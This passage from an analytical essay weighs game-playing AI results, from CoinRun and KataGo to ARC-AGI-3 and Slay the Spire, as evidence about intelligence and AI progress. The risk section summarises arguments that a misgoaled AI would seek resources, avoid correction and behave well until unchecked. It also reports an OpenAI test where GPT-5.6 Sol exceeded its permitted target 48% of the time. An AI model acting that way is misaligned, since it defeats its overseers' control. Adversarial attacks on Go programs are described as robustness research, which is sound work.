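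These quantities depend on the same kind of uncomputable program length as Legg and Hutter's measure. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing two systems with similar prior knowledge and checking which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. He also thinks the tasks should matter to people, and rejects the idea of a universal scale. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

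### AdA and the Minecraft team under both definitions

Gemini 4 Argon would score far higher than AdA under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Their formula scores an agent as it is when play begins, with no deduction for what it learned earlier. Gemini can attempt any game described to it in text, while AdA's network accepts only XLand's images and goal codes. Minecraft itself would hardly affect Gemini's score, because the formula gives very little weight to worlds with such complicated rules. The score would depend much more on the many simpler worlds that Gemini can also handle.

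Killing the dragon counts for much less under Chollet's definition, because Gemini very probably had nearly all the knowledge it needed from pretraining, which left little to generalise. AdA had to discover a hidden rule in each new XLand game and did so within minutes. On those games alone, AdA could score higher than Gemini did in Minecraft.

This result depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the trained AdA network, its 100 billion training steps count as prior knowledge, to the extent that they are relevant to the new game. If it is the untrained network together with the training program, those steps count as experience. The result depends just as much on the choice of tasks. If they covered a broad range of what people do, AdA would have no skill at most of them and Gemini would be ahead again.

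The definitions differ less on GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Astra did well in many unfamiliar games, which raises its score under Legg and Hutter's definition, and it needed few actions to learn them, which raises its score under Chollet's. It remains unclear how much Astra had practised on similar games. Such practice would lower its score under Chollet's formula but not under Legg and Hutter's.

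### How much of human speed comes from prior knowledge

People also bring years of experience to a new game. To measure how much this helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door. They changed how it looked but kept its layout, rules and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

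| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Blocks everywhere, so that real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different, among similar background textures | 7.6 minutes |
| All these cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

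In the original game, nearly every player reached the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Players of the hardest version died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and their movements looked almost random. Many gave up, and several of those who finished said they had done it only by memorising the game. Players still had the advantage of knowing that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the character left.

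The learning agents of the time couldn't solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the cues removed. The agent, which earned a curiosity bonus, needed about 4 million either way, roughly 1,300 times as many as people in the first version and 600 times as many in the second.

Removing the cues halved the measured gap in learning speed, even though the agent hadn't improved. In the larger game, hiding everything slowed people down by a factor of 11. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 120. This extrapolation between two games is rough, but a large part of the difference clearly comes from what people know beforehand. A large gap remains, and some of it may come from prior knowledge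 that the new graphics left intact.

The agent also had some built-in assumptions. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess and ended the game, while a program making random moves collected almost four times as much reward from hidden places.

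ARC-AGI-3's designers removed recognisable pictures, but the games still have objects that stand out from the background. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, that cue mattered more than knowing what the objects were. People playing ARC-AGI-3 therefore keep one of their most useful kinds of prior knowledge, so the human baseline is still an unequal comparison for an agent that starts from random weights. A pretrained model may have much of this knowledge too, but nobody has measured whether it has as much as people do.

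### More levels help, if they vary in the right way

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle new ones. They created CoinRun for this purpose, the game in which other researchers later moved the coin. They trained separate agents from scratch with PPO for 256 million steps each, changing only the number of levels available. They repeated the experiment with mazes in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it.

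| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels solved | CoinRun, new levels solved | Mazes, training levels solved | Mazes, new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved 99.4% of them but only 66.6% of new ones. The gap nearly disappeared with 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and 128,000 in the mazes. The network's design also mattered, since a smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training also improved its results on new levels.

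By this measure, the agents generalised almost perfectly. But the coin was also at the far right of the test levels, so this measure could not detect the weakness that other researchers found when they moved the coin.

Atari agents show the same weakness when researchers make a game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed values in the games' memory to produce more than 200 variations. In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use it to judge where the ball is. In one variation, the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the opponent easier to beat but removes that cue.

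One study compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. The people practised for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and most of their scores fell sharply on the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped well with changes of colour but usually not with changes to the gameplay.

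The paper's title overstates its evidence. IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average across a wider set of variations, because it had started so far ahead. The experiment shows that agents often rely on shortcuts, but it tests only one part of human intelligence. It also provides little evidence about pretrained models or agents trained on varied games, since all its agents had learned a single game from scratch.

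An earlier paper, *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), suggests that what an agent learns can matter as much as how much it practises. It compared two agents on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A3C learned a policy, while Schema Networks learned rules of cause and effect, such as how a ball moves after it hits a paddle, and used them to plan. When the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points and Schema Networks 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the scores were 9.6 and 35.2.

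This experiment is weak evidence that a tiny change can ruin a deep learning agent, though people often cite it as proof. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what Atari agents usually get, and the paper gives no score for it on the standard game, so it may have played poorly even before the change. Schema Networks also received the position and type of every object, but A3C scored only 11.1 points with the raised paddle even when it got this information too. The experiment shows that an agent with accurate rules for a game can cope with a new layout without further training, at least in a simple world where nothing happens by chance.

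### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs have far more practice than the Breakout agent, and they play better than any person. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned through self-play and searches ahead before each move. South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played it in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

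Yet a much weaker player can beat KataGo by exploiting a particular mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary, a program that learns only to defeat one opponent, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by setting up a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

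The original adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from such positions. The retrained program could beat the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones.
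- **Repeated attack and defence.** The team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary then won 81% of games against it when it searched 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program.
- **A different kind of network.** The team replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer and trained it to professional strength. It fell for the same attack.

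People find the new versions of the ring about as easy to defend against as the old one, but the programs seem to learn each version separately. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists other superhuman programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this, because an agent that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that sets up such odd positions. Hide-and-seek agents are trained the same way, so they may also be strong only against the strategies their opponents happened to try.

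KataGo's training project had switched to transformer models by September 2026. This may make the program stronger, but the 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect it to remove this weakness. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could still beat the best programs with deliberately strange play, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. His claim, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported from a livestream in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), is an expert's opinion and not a test result.

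### Four conclusions from one demonstration

When a hide-and-seek agent drags a ramp to a wall and climbs over it, a viewer may draw several conclusions, each of which needs different evidence. The viewer may conclude that trial and error can produce this behaviour, that the training method would work in other worlds, that the agent understands what a ramp does, or that it could use one in a different game.

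One success is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, so all eight cases do so, including the single dragon kill and Astra's one win at NetHack. But each case shows what the agent can do with the whole setup, including any saved states, interface or source code. Go-Explore's highest score, for instance, depended on saved states and hand-chosen features.

A method is general if it works in many environments without being redesigned for each one. DreamerV3 is a good example, because it worked in Minecraft even though its designers had not tuned it for that game. Agent57 is another, because it used the same settings on 57 Atari games. Researchers have also used PPO in hide-and-seek, CoinRun and Craftax. But a general method doesn't necessarily produce a general agent. Agent57 has to learn each game separately, and an agent trained on Pong can't play Breakout.

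Saying that an agent "understands" a mechanism here means only that it has learned what causes what and acts on it. Researchers can test this by changing the mechanism and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Sokoban provides the best evidence of understanding, since researchers found planned routes inside the network, edited them and changed what the agent did. AdA's use of hidden rules is also evidence of understanding, though researchers inferred it from behaviour alone. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 notes are weaker evidence because neither the notes nor the agent was tested as the Sokoban network was. The CoinRun agent and KataGo's lost rings are evidence against understanding, because both agents were highly skilled but made a basic mistake about their game.

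Evidence that a skill carries over must come from tasks the agent did not train on. XLand provides such evidence for new combinations of familiar parts, and ARC-AGI-3 provides it for games with different mechanisms. Hide-and-seek provides little, and the usual test in Montezuma's Revenge provides none. The Sokoban case shows that an agent can understand a task without its skill carrying over to new ones. One agent could plan on boards of the size it had trained on, but a similar agent failed on most larger boards.

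### Can broad training close the gap?

The first argument for broad training is that more variety often reduces these failures. Moving the coin in a small share of levels helped in CoinRun, and a large enough supply of mazes closed the gap in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. XLand varied whole games as well as levels, and AdA did better when it had more games to learn from.

Pretrained models have the broadest training of all, and Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than people. Dubey and colleagues' results strengthen this argument, because people are also much slower when their earlier experience no longer applies. If human flexibility rests partly on broad experience, there is no obvious reason an artificial learner couldn't gain it the same way.

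The best argument on the other side is that training protects an agent only against the kinds of variation it includes, and nobody can list every kind in advance. KataGo had a huge amount of practice and even trained on examples of the attack that was beating it, but each time a new adversary found another version. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, which suggests that the program still lacks a simple general idea that would cover all the cases. Average scores can't reveal such gaps, since KataGo wins nearly all its ordinary games. A model that does well on 55 new puzzle games could have similar gaps, because the designers of those games were not searching for its weaknesses.

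However, the Go results are weaker evidence against broad training than they first appear. KataGo had an enormous amount of practice, but only at one game and mostly against itself. The defences added examples of one kind of attack, not a wider range of tasks. The results show that a large amount of experience does not make up for a lack of variety, which supporters of broad training would accept.

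On balance, the evidence suggests that broad training raises average performance on new tasks. It gives much less reason to expect reliable performance when someone is looking for a weakness. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by training an adversary against a broadly trained agent, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo, and measuring how much computing power it takes to find a failure that a person would easily avoid.

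## How game-playing agents are used as evidence about AI progress

Both sides in the argument about how fast AI is progressing cite Go programs. The programs outplay every professional, but an amateur who knows the right trick can beat them. How much either fact should change a forecast of general AI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) depends on how much more or less likely that fact would be if general AI were near than if it were not.

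### When a demonstration should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio divides the first of those probabilities by the second. Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if near) / P(result if not near)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. An agent then finishes a hard game. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if general AI will arrive in that time and 0.6 if it won't. The first probability is 1.5 times the second, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. The increase is small because the result was likely either way, even if the game was very hard.

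Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose each attempt at another task succeeds with probability 0.3 if general AI is near and 0.1 if it isn't. Starting again from 20%, the effect of a success depends on how many attempts there were:

| What the forecaster learns | Probability if near | Probability if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeded | 0.30 | 0.10 | 43% |
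| At least one of ten attempts succeeded | 0.97 | 0.65 | 27% |
| Exactly one of ten attempts succeeded | 0.12 | 0.39 | 7% |

Someone who sees only a video of the successful run can't know which row applies. If nine failures came before it, the full record should lower the forecast. *Amber Eye*, by an anonymous developer called 8e9f, avoids this problem by linking to recordings of all 100 test games played by a Slay the Spire card game program, including the ten losses.

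Developers can also choose which test conditions to advertise. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, while ARC Prize's summary opens with 62.7%, the score from the standard harness. Both figures are correct, but they come from different test conditions.

Choosing what counts as progress after seeing the results has a similar effect. Nobody had named box surfing in advance as a sign of progress in hide-and-seek. If 20 different surprises each had an independent 10% chance of appearing, whether or not general AI was near, at least one would appear 88% of the time.

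A pattern in a few games can also mislead. After two of AlphaGo's five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, thought the program tended to win games that had looked evenly balanced to human experts. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky (2016) added a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* saying that this loss had at least partly invalidated his reading.

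### AlphaGo Zero and the "foom" debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without data from human games, and was superhuman after three days.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to hold that an AI system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. A single laboratory built it, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's, with one neural network instead of two. Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging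 a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field, even narrow systems should not advance the way it did. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world suited to self-play, and replied that people had the same closed world to learn from and took centuries.

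Hanson answered that the debate was about a system outgrowing the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long produced simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He expected more of them, but saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, so he thought the best evidence would be the eventual complexity of broadly capable systems.

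Hanson thought one more powerful tool was about as likely under either view, so for him the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view made such a result improbable. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the narrower claim that a program needs human expertise to surpass experts, at least where it can practise in a perfect simulator. It is weak evidence about breadth of ability, because each network it trained could only play Go.

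Language models have since given both men evidence for their views. A fairly uniform kind of network now handles a huge range of tasks, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He added that this also made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. But these models depend on an enormous amount of human writing, and no company's public models are far ahead of the others. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 169 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166.

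### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, used games as evidence in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that researchers should work on search and learning because both keep improving as computation grows. He described a cycle in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a general method that makes better use of cheaper computation eventually overtakes it. That method was massive search in chess and search combined with self-play in Go. Sutton found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

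The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in "A Better Lesson", that human knowledge had moved to a different part of the system. For example, people designed convolutional networks around the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar point in 2018 about AlphaGo Zero, whose designers had supplied the rules, the tree search and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position. Go-Explore fits both sides of the argument, since it used a simple search to succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier agents had long failed, but needed features that people had chosen to reach its highest scores.

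In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues objected that DQN had about 924 hours of experience with each Atari game, while the professional tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours. They also proposed new goals for the game Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person who can play the game can attempt any of these immediately, but DQN would have to learn a new policy, because it had learned which actions lead to points and had no separate knowledge of how the game works.

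In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver (who had led the AlphaGo project), Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further. They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel that seeks food. To do this well, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and keep other squirrels from stealing them, but it doesn't need a separate reward for each ability.

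Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number can't adequately represent several conflicting aims, and that an agent limited to a single reward number could be unsafe. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, even with a failure after a billion steps, because Silver and his co-authors didn't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. DQN, for example, had the right reward in Montezuma's Revenge and still scored almost nothing, but defenders can reply that a better learner would have found the key from the same reward. Later learners did, though most of them also had a novelty bonus.

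DeepMind announced XLand two months after *Reward is Enough* appeared, and XLand looked like a test of the paper's idea. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters discuss new results, debated what it meant for their AI timelines. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how much computation the agents had used. This mattered because a method that needed little computation could be repeated on a much larger scale.

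XLand gave forecasters little reason to change their forecast if they already expected varied training to help agents with new games. The most general systems of 2026 were also developed differently, learning first from human text and images. Anyone who predicted faster progress because of XLand may have been right about the speed but wrong about what would produce it.

### What the coin and the cheese add to arguments about risk

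Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the danger of a wrongly learned goal in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), two years before the CoinRun agent ran past its coin. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann later used goal misgeneralisation as one step in a longer argument, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). In outline, the argument runs:

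1. Training can produce a skilled system with the wrong goal, as it did with the coin and the cheese.
2. A very capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid correction, since both help with most goals.
3. If it understood that people were training it, it could behave well until they stopped checking.

The games are direct evidence for the first step because they provide a clear counterexample to the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal, and one is enough to refute it. They provide almost no evidence for the other two steps. No one has found a representation of its trainers in the CoinRun agent, and the agent did not try to hide where it was going.

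Sceptics can also point out that the researchers arranged the failure by putting every coin in the same place. An experiment built to produce an error will probably produce it whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so the result should barely change anyone's estimate of that danger. Moving the coin in a few training levels also greatly reduced the error. The reply is that the researchers could do this because they knew which two goals to separate, and nobody knows all the goals that would need separating for a system that acts in the wider world.

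Tests on current models give more direct evidence of how those models behave. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measured behaviour in one kind of situation, so it does not show what goal produced the better behaviour.

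### Game milestones and the forecasts

Forecasts avoid the problem of choosing targets after the results are known. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would reach 32 milestones. The years below are roughly when the median respondent expected a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Expected | What happened |
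|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | late: people still beat the leading programs in 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | roughly on time: Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | partly: AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but not from video |
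| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | partly: EfficientZero reached human level on half of a 26-game set in 2021, after two hours |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | about five years early: Agent57 in 2020, on the standard set of 57 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2028 | not yet due; GPT-6 Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's small puzzle games efficiently |
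| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 2034 | not yet due; leading programs learn from millions of games |

The milestone that came earliest allowed unlimited practice, and Agent57 practiced a great deal. Progress was less impressive on the survey's milestones that limited practice. To illustrate how much more AI systems practice than humans in Go, Grace and colleagues roughly estimated that AlphaGo had played 100 million games against itself and Lee Sedol had played 50,000 in his life.

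The survey took place after AlphaGo's victory, so it has no forecast for it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, had guessed that such a victory would take another ten years, but it took two. More recently, François Chollet guessed at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a leading model might saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. By his reckoning, this took about six months.

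The game results of those years hardly changed researchers' forecasts for AI in general. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, after Agent57, AlphaStar and Pluribus, the date was 2060. In the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT had been available for less than a year, it was 2047. Each survey had different respondents, which may explain some of the change. Still, researchers seem to have changed their forecasts more in response to a language model that millions of people could try than to six years of records in games.

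### Learning from experience, or from people

Silver and Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that learning from human data would soon reach its limits, because it can't take an agent beyond what people already know. They wanted agents that

- learn over one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations;
- act on their surroundings directly, and not just through text;
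- receive rewards from measurable results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of an answer;
- plan with a model of what their actions will cause.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses DeepMind's AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

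In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two explain their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation and needs constant correction. By this argument, a model whose weights stay fixed after training will always fall behind somewhere. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls training on synthetic data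 "a big mistake".

Experiments support part of this. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks. A standard network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn. It repeatedly resets a small share of the least-used units to random weights. Sutton is also confident that it can cure forgetting, a separate problem in which a network loses old tasks even if it remains good at learning new ones.

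Language models' results in long games are the obvious counterevidence to Sutton and Silver's argument. With fixed weights, Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft, and GPT-6 Astra finished NetHack in games run by Kenny. But both models already knew these games well, so the wins show that human knowledge can take an agent a long way, which Sutton and Silver never denied.

#### Slay the Spire

Agents of both kinds play Slay the Spire, so it allows a more direct comparison. The player climbs a tower, fights with a deck of cards, and adds to the deck along the way. A card that helps now may weaken the deck ten fights later, and a lost fight ends the run.

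Epoch AI tests language models on the game by having them click on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the easiest difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. The hardest difficulty is another matter:

| Player | Slay the Spire, hardest difficulty | Slay the Spire 2, hardest difficulty |
|---|---|---|
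| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Amber Eye | 90% | does not play it |
| AlphaDefect | does not play it | 80% |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | about 95% |

Amber Eye started with almost no knowledge of the game. It used the same kind of self-teaching as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and played about 13.8 million games in a month on one desktop computer, or roughly five a second. *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (Kaneko, 2026), an interview in Japanese, describes AlphaDefect, a research program for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2.

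These results support Sutton's view on peak skill. Practice took Amber Eye to about the level of the best human players, while models with vast general knowledge lose at least four runs in five. But the rows aren't fully comparable. Amber Eye plays only one of the game's characters, receives the state of the game as data and examines up to 262,000 positions per move. Because it was tested on 100 games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so it may not be better than the best human players.

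The sequel came out in 2026, so the models know much less about it. Mantell and Stewart take Astra's 35% on the sequel as a sign that its skill doesn't come solely from prior knowledge. They also warn that the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the rise from 17% to 35% doesn't mean Astra plays the sequel better.

Another study tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 on the original *Slay the Spire* at its highest difficulty and found that they struggled particularly late in a run. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026) attributes their deaths to playing too safely. A deck built without taking risks early on is too weak for the last fights.

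At one point, traders in Manifold's market *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* put the chance of this happening at the easiest difficulty by the end of 2027 at 42%. "Reliably" means a better than 75% chance of winning three runs in a row, which requires a win rate of about 91%. Astra's 98% win rate in the original game would exceed that if it carried over to the sequel.

#### Getting better with practice

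Sutton's claim that agents must keep learning is easier to test in a game unfamiliar to models. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. Models played the same opening section 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so models could experiment in the earlier ones.

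In July, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly improved. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a random player 3.5. The two models took 2.1, and practice didn't reduce it. They also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. Even with a detailed strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

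Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing how a model does when it gets ten games with how it does when it gets only two and has to score immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

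The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI measured human improvement by comparing the first two games with the last two for the 13 people who finished the experiment. The first two games didn't count towards their scores, which may have made their improvement look larger than it was.

GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem when it discovered, as the best human player had, how to use one card to avoid most of the fatigue and travel. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than a single discovery. It made this change after seeing a result, but it disclosed that, reran several models and found that the ban made no significant difference to the other models' results.

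A model with fixed weights can therefore learn from practice through its notes, which weakens the strong form of Sutton's argument. But this result doesn't show that notes can replace learning in the weights. An outside audit in July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Ten games are also a short test compared with years in a job.

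### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to think the age of general AI had begun. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads this as a claim about how people will look back on the moment, since OpenAI did not say that Astra had passed any test of general intelligence.

Marcus (2026) replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he labelled very tentative. He called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra's ARC-AGI-3 notes looked to him like a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects and rules that a system can reason with. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models.

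This only partly vindicates Marcus. He was right that explicit models of a game are useful, but Astra writes them in a shorthand it devised itself, and OpenAI has not reported building in a separate symbolic component. Sutton could equally count the models as something a general learning method discovered.

Marcus denied that the score proved general intelligence, and said the main unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given early access but sceptics had not, which is another example of the selection problem.

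He also listed ten tasks for AI in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. One was to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in its world. In September he knew of no AI that had done any of the ten. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games come close to the video game task, but those games are played on small grids of coloured squares, and the task covers a far wider range of games.

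### Do game scores predict skill at work?

Faldor and colleagues justify their Minecraft run partly by saying that complex software engineering and business tasks require the same long-term planning and coordination. Epoch AI likewise suggests that a model that plays Slay the Spire well through the game's screen may be better equipped for computer work. Both claims are plausible, but neither project tested whether models with higher game scores also perform better at such work.

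Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research, with about as much background as a new employee would get. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first, but no model reliably met the organisation's standard. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

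In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter. This gap fits what Marcus expected, but many people who think general AI is near would also expect AI to master puzzle games before open-ended work.

According to OpenAI's figures, the score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness rose about eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, the score rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship between gains in games and gains in computer work, and Sol's low game score was partly due to the harness.

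A correlation between game scores and work scores across many models would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the two scores would rise together even if game skill contributed nothing to work performance. It would be more informative to compare models with the same overall ability and see whether those that are better at games also do better work.

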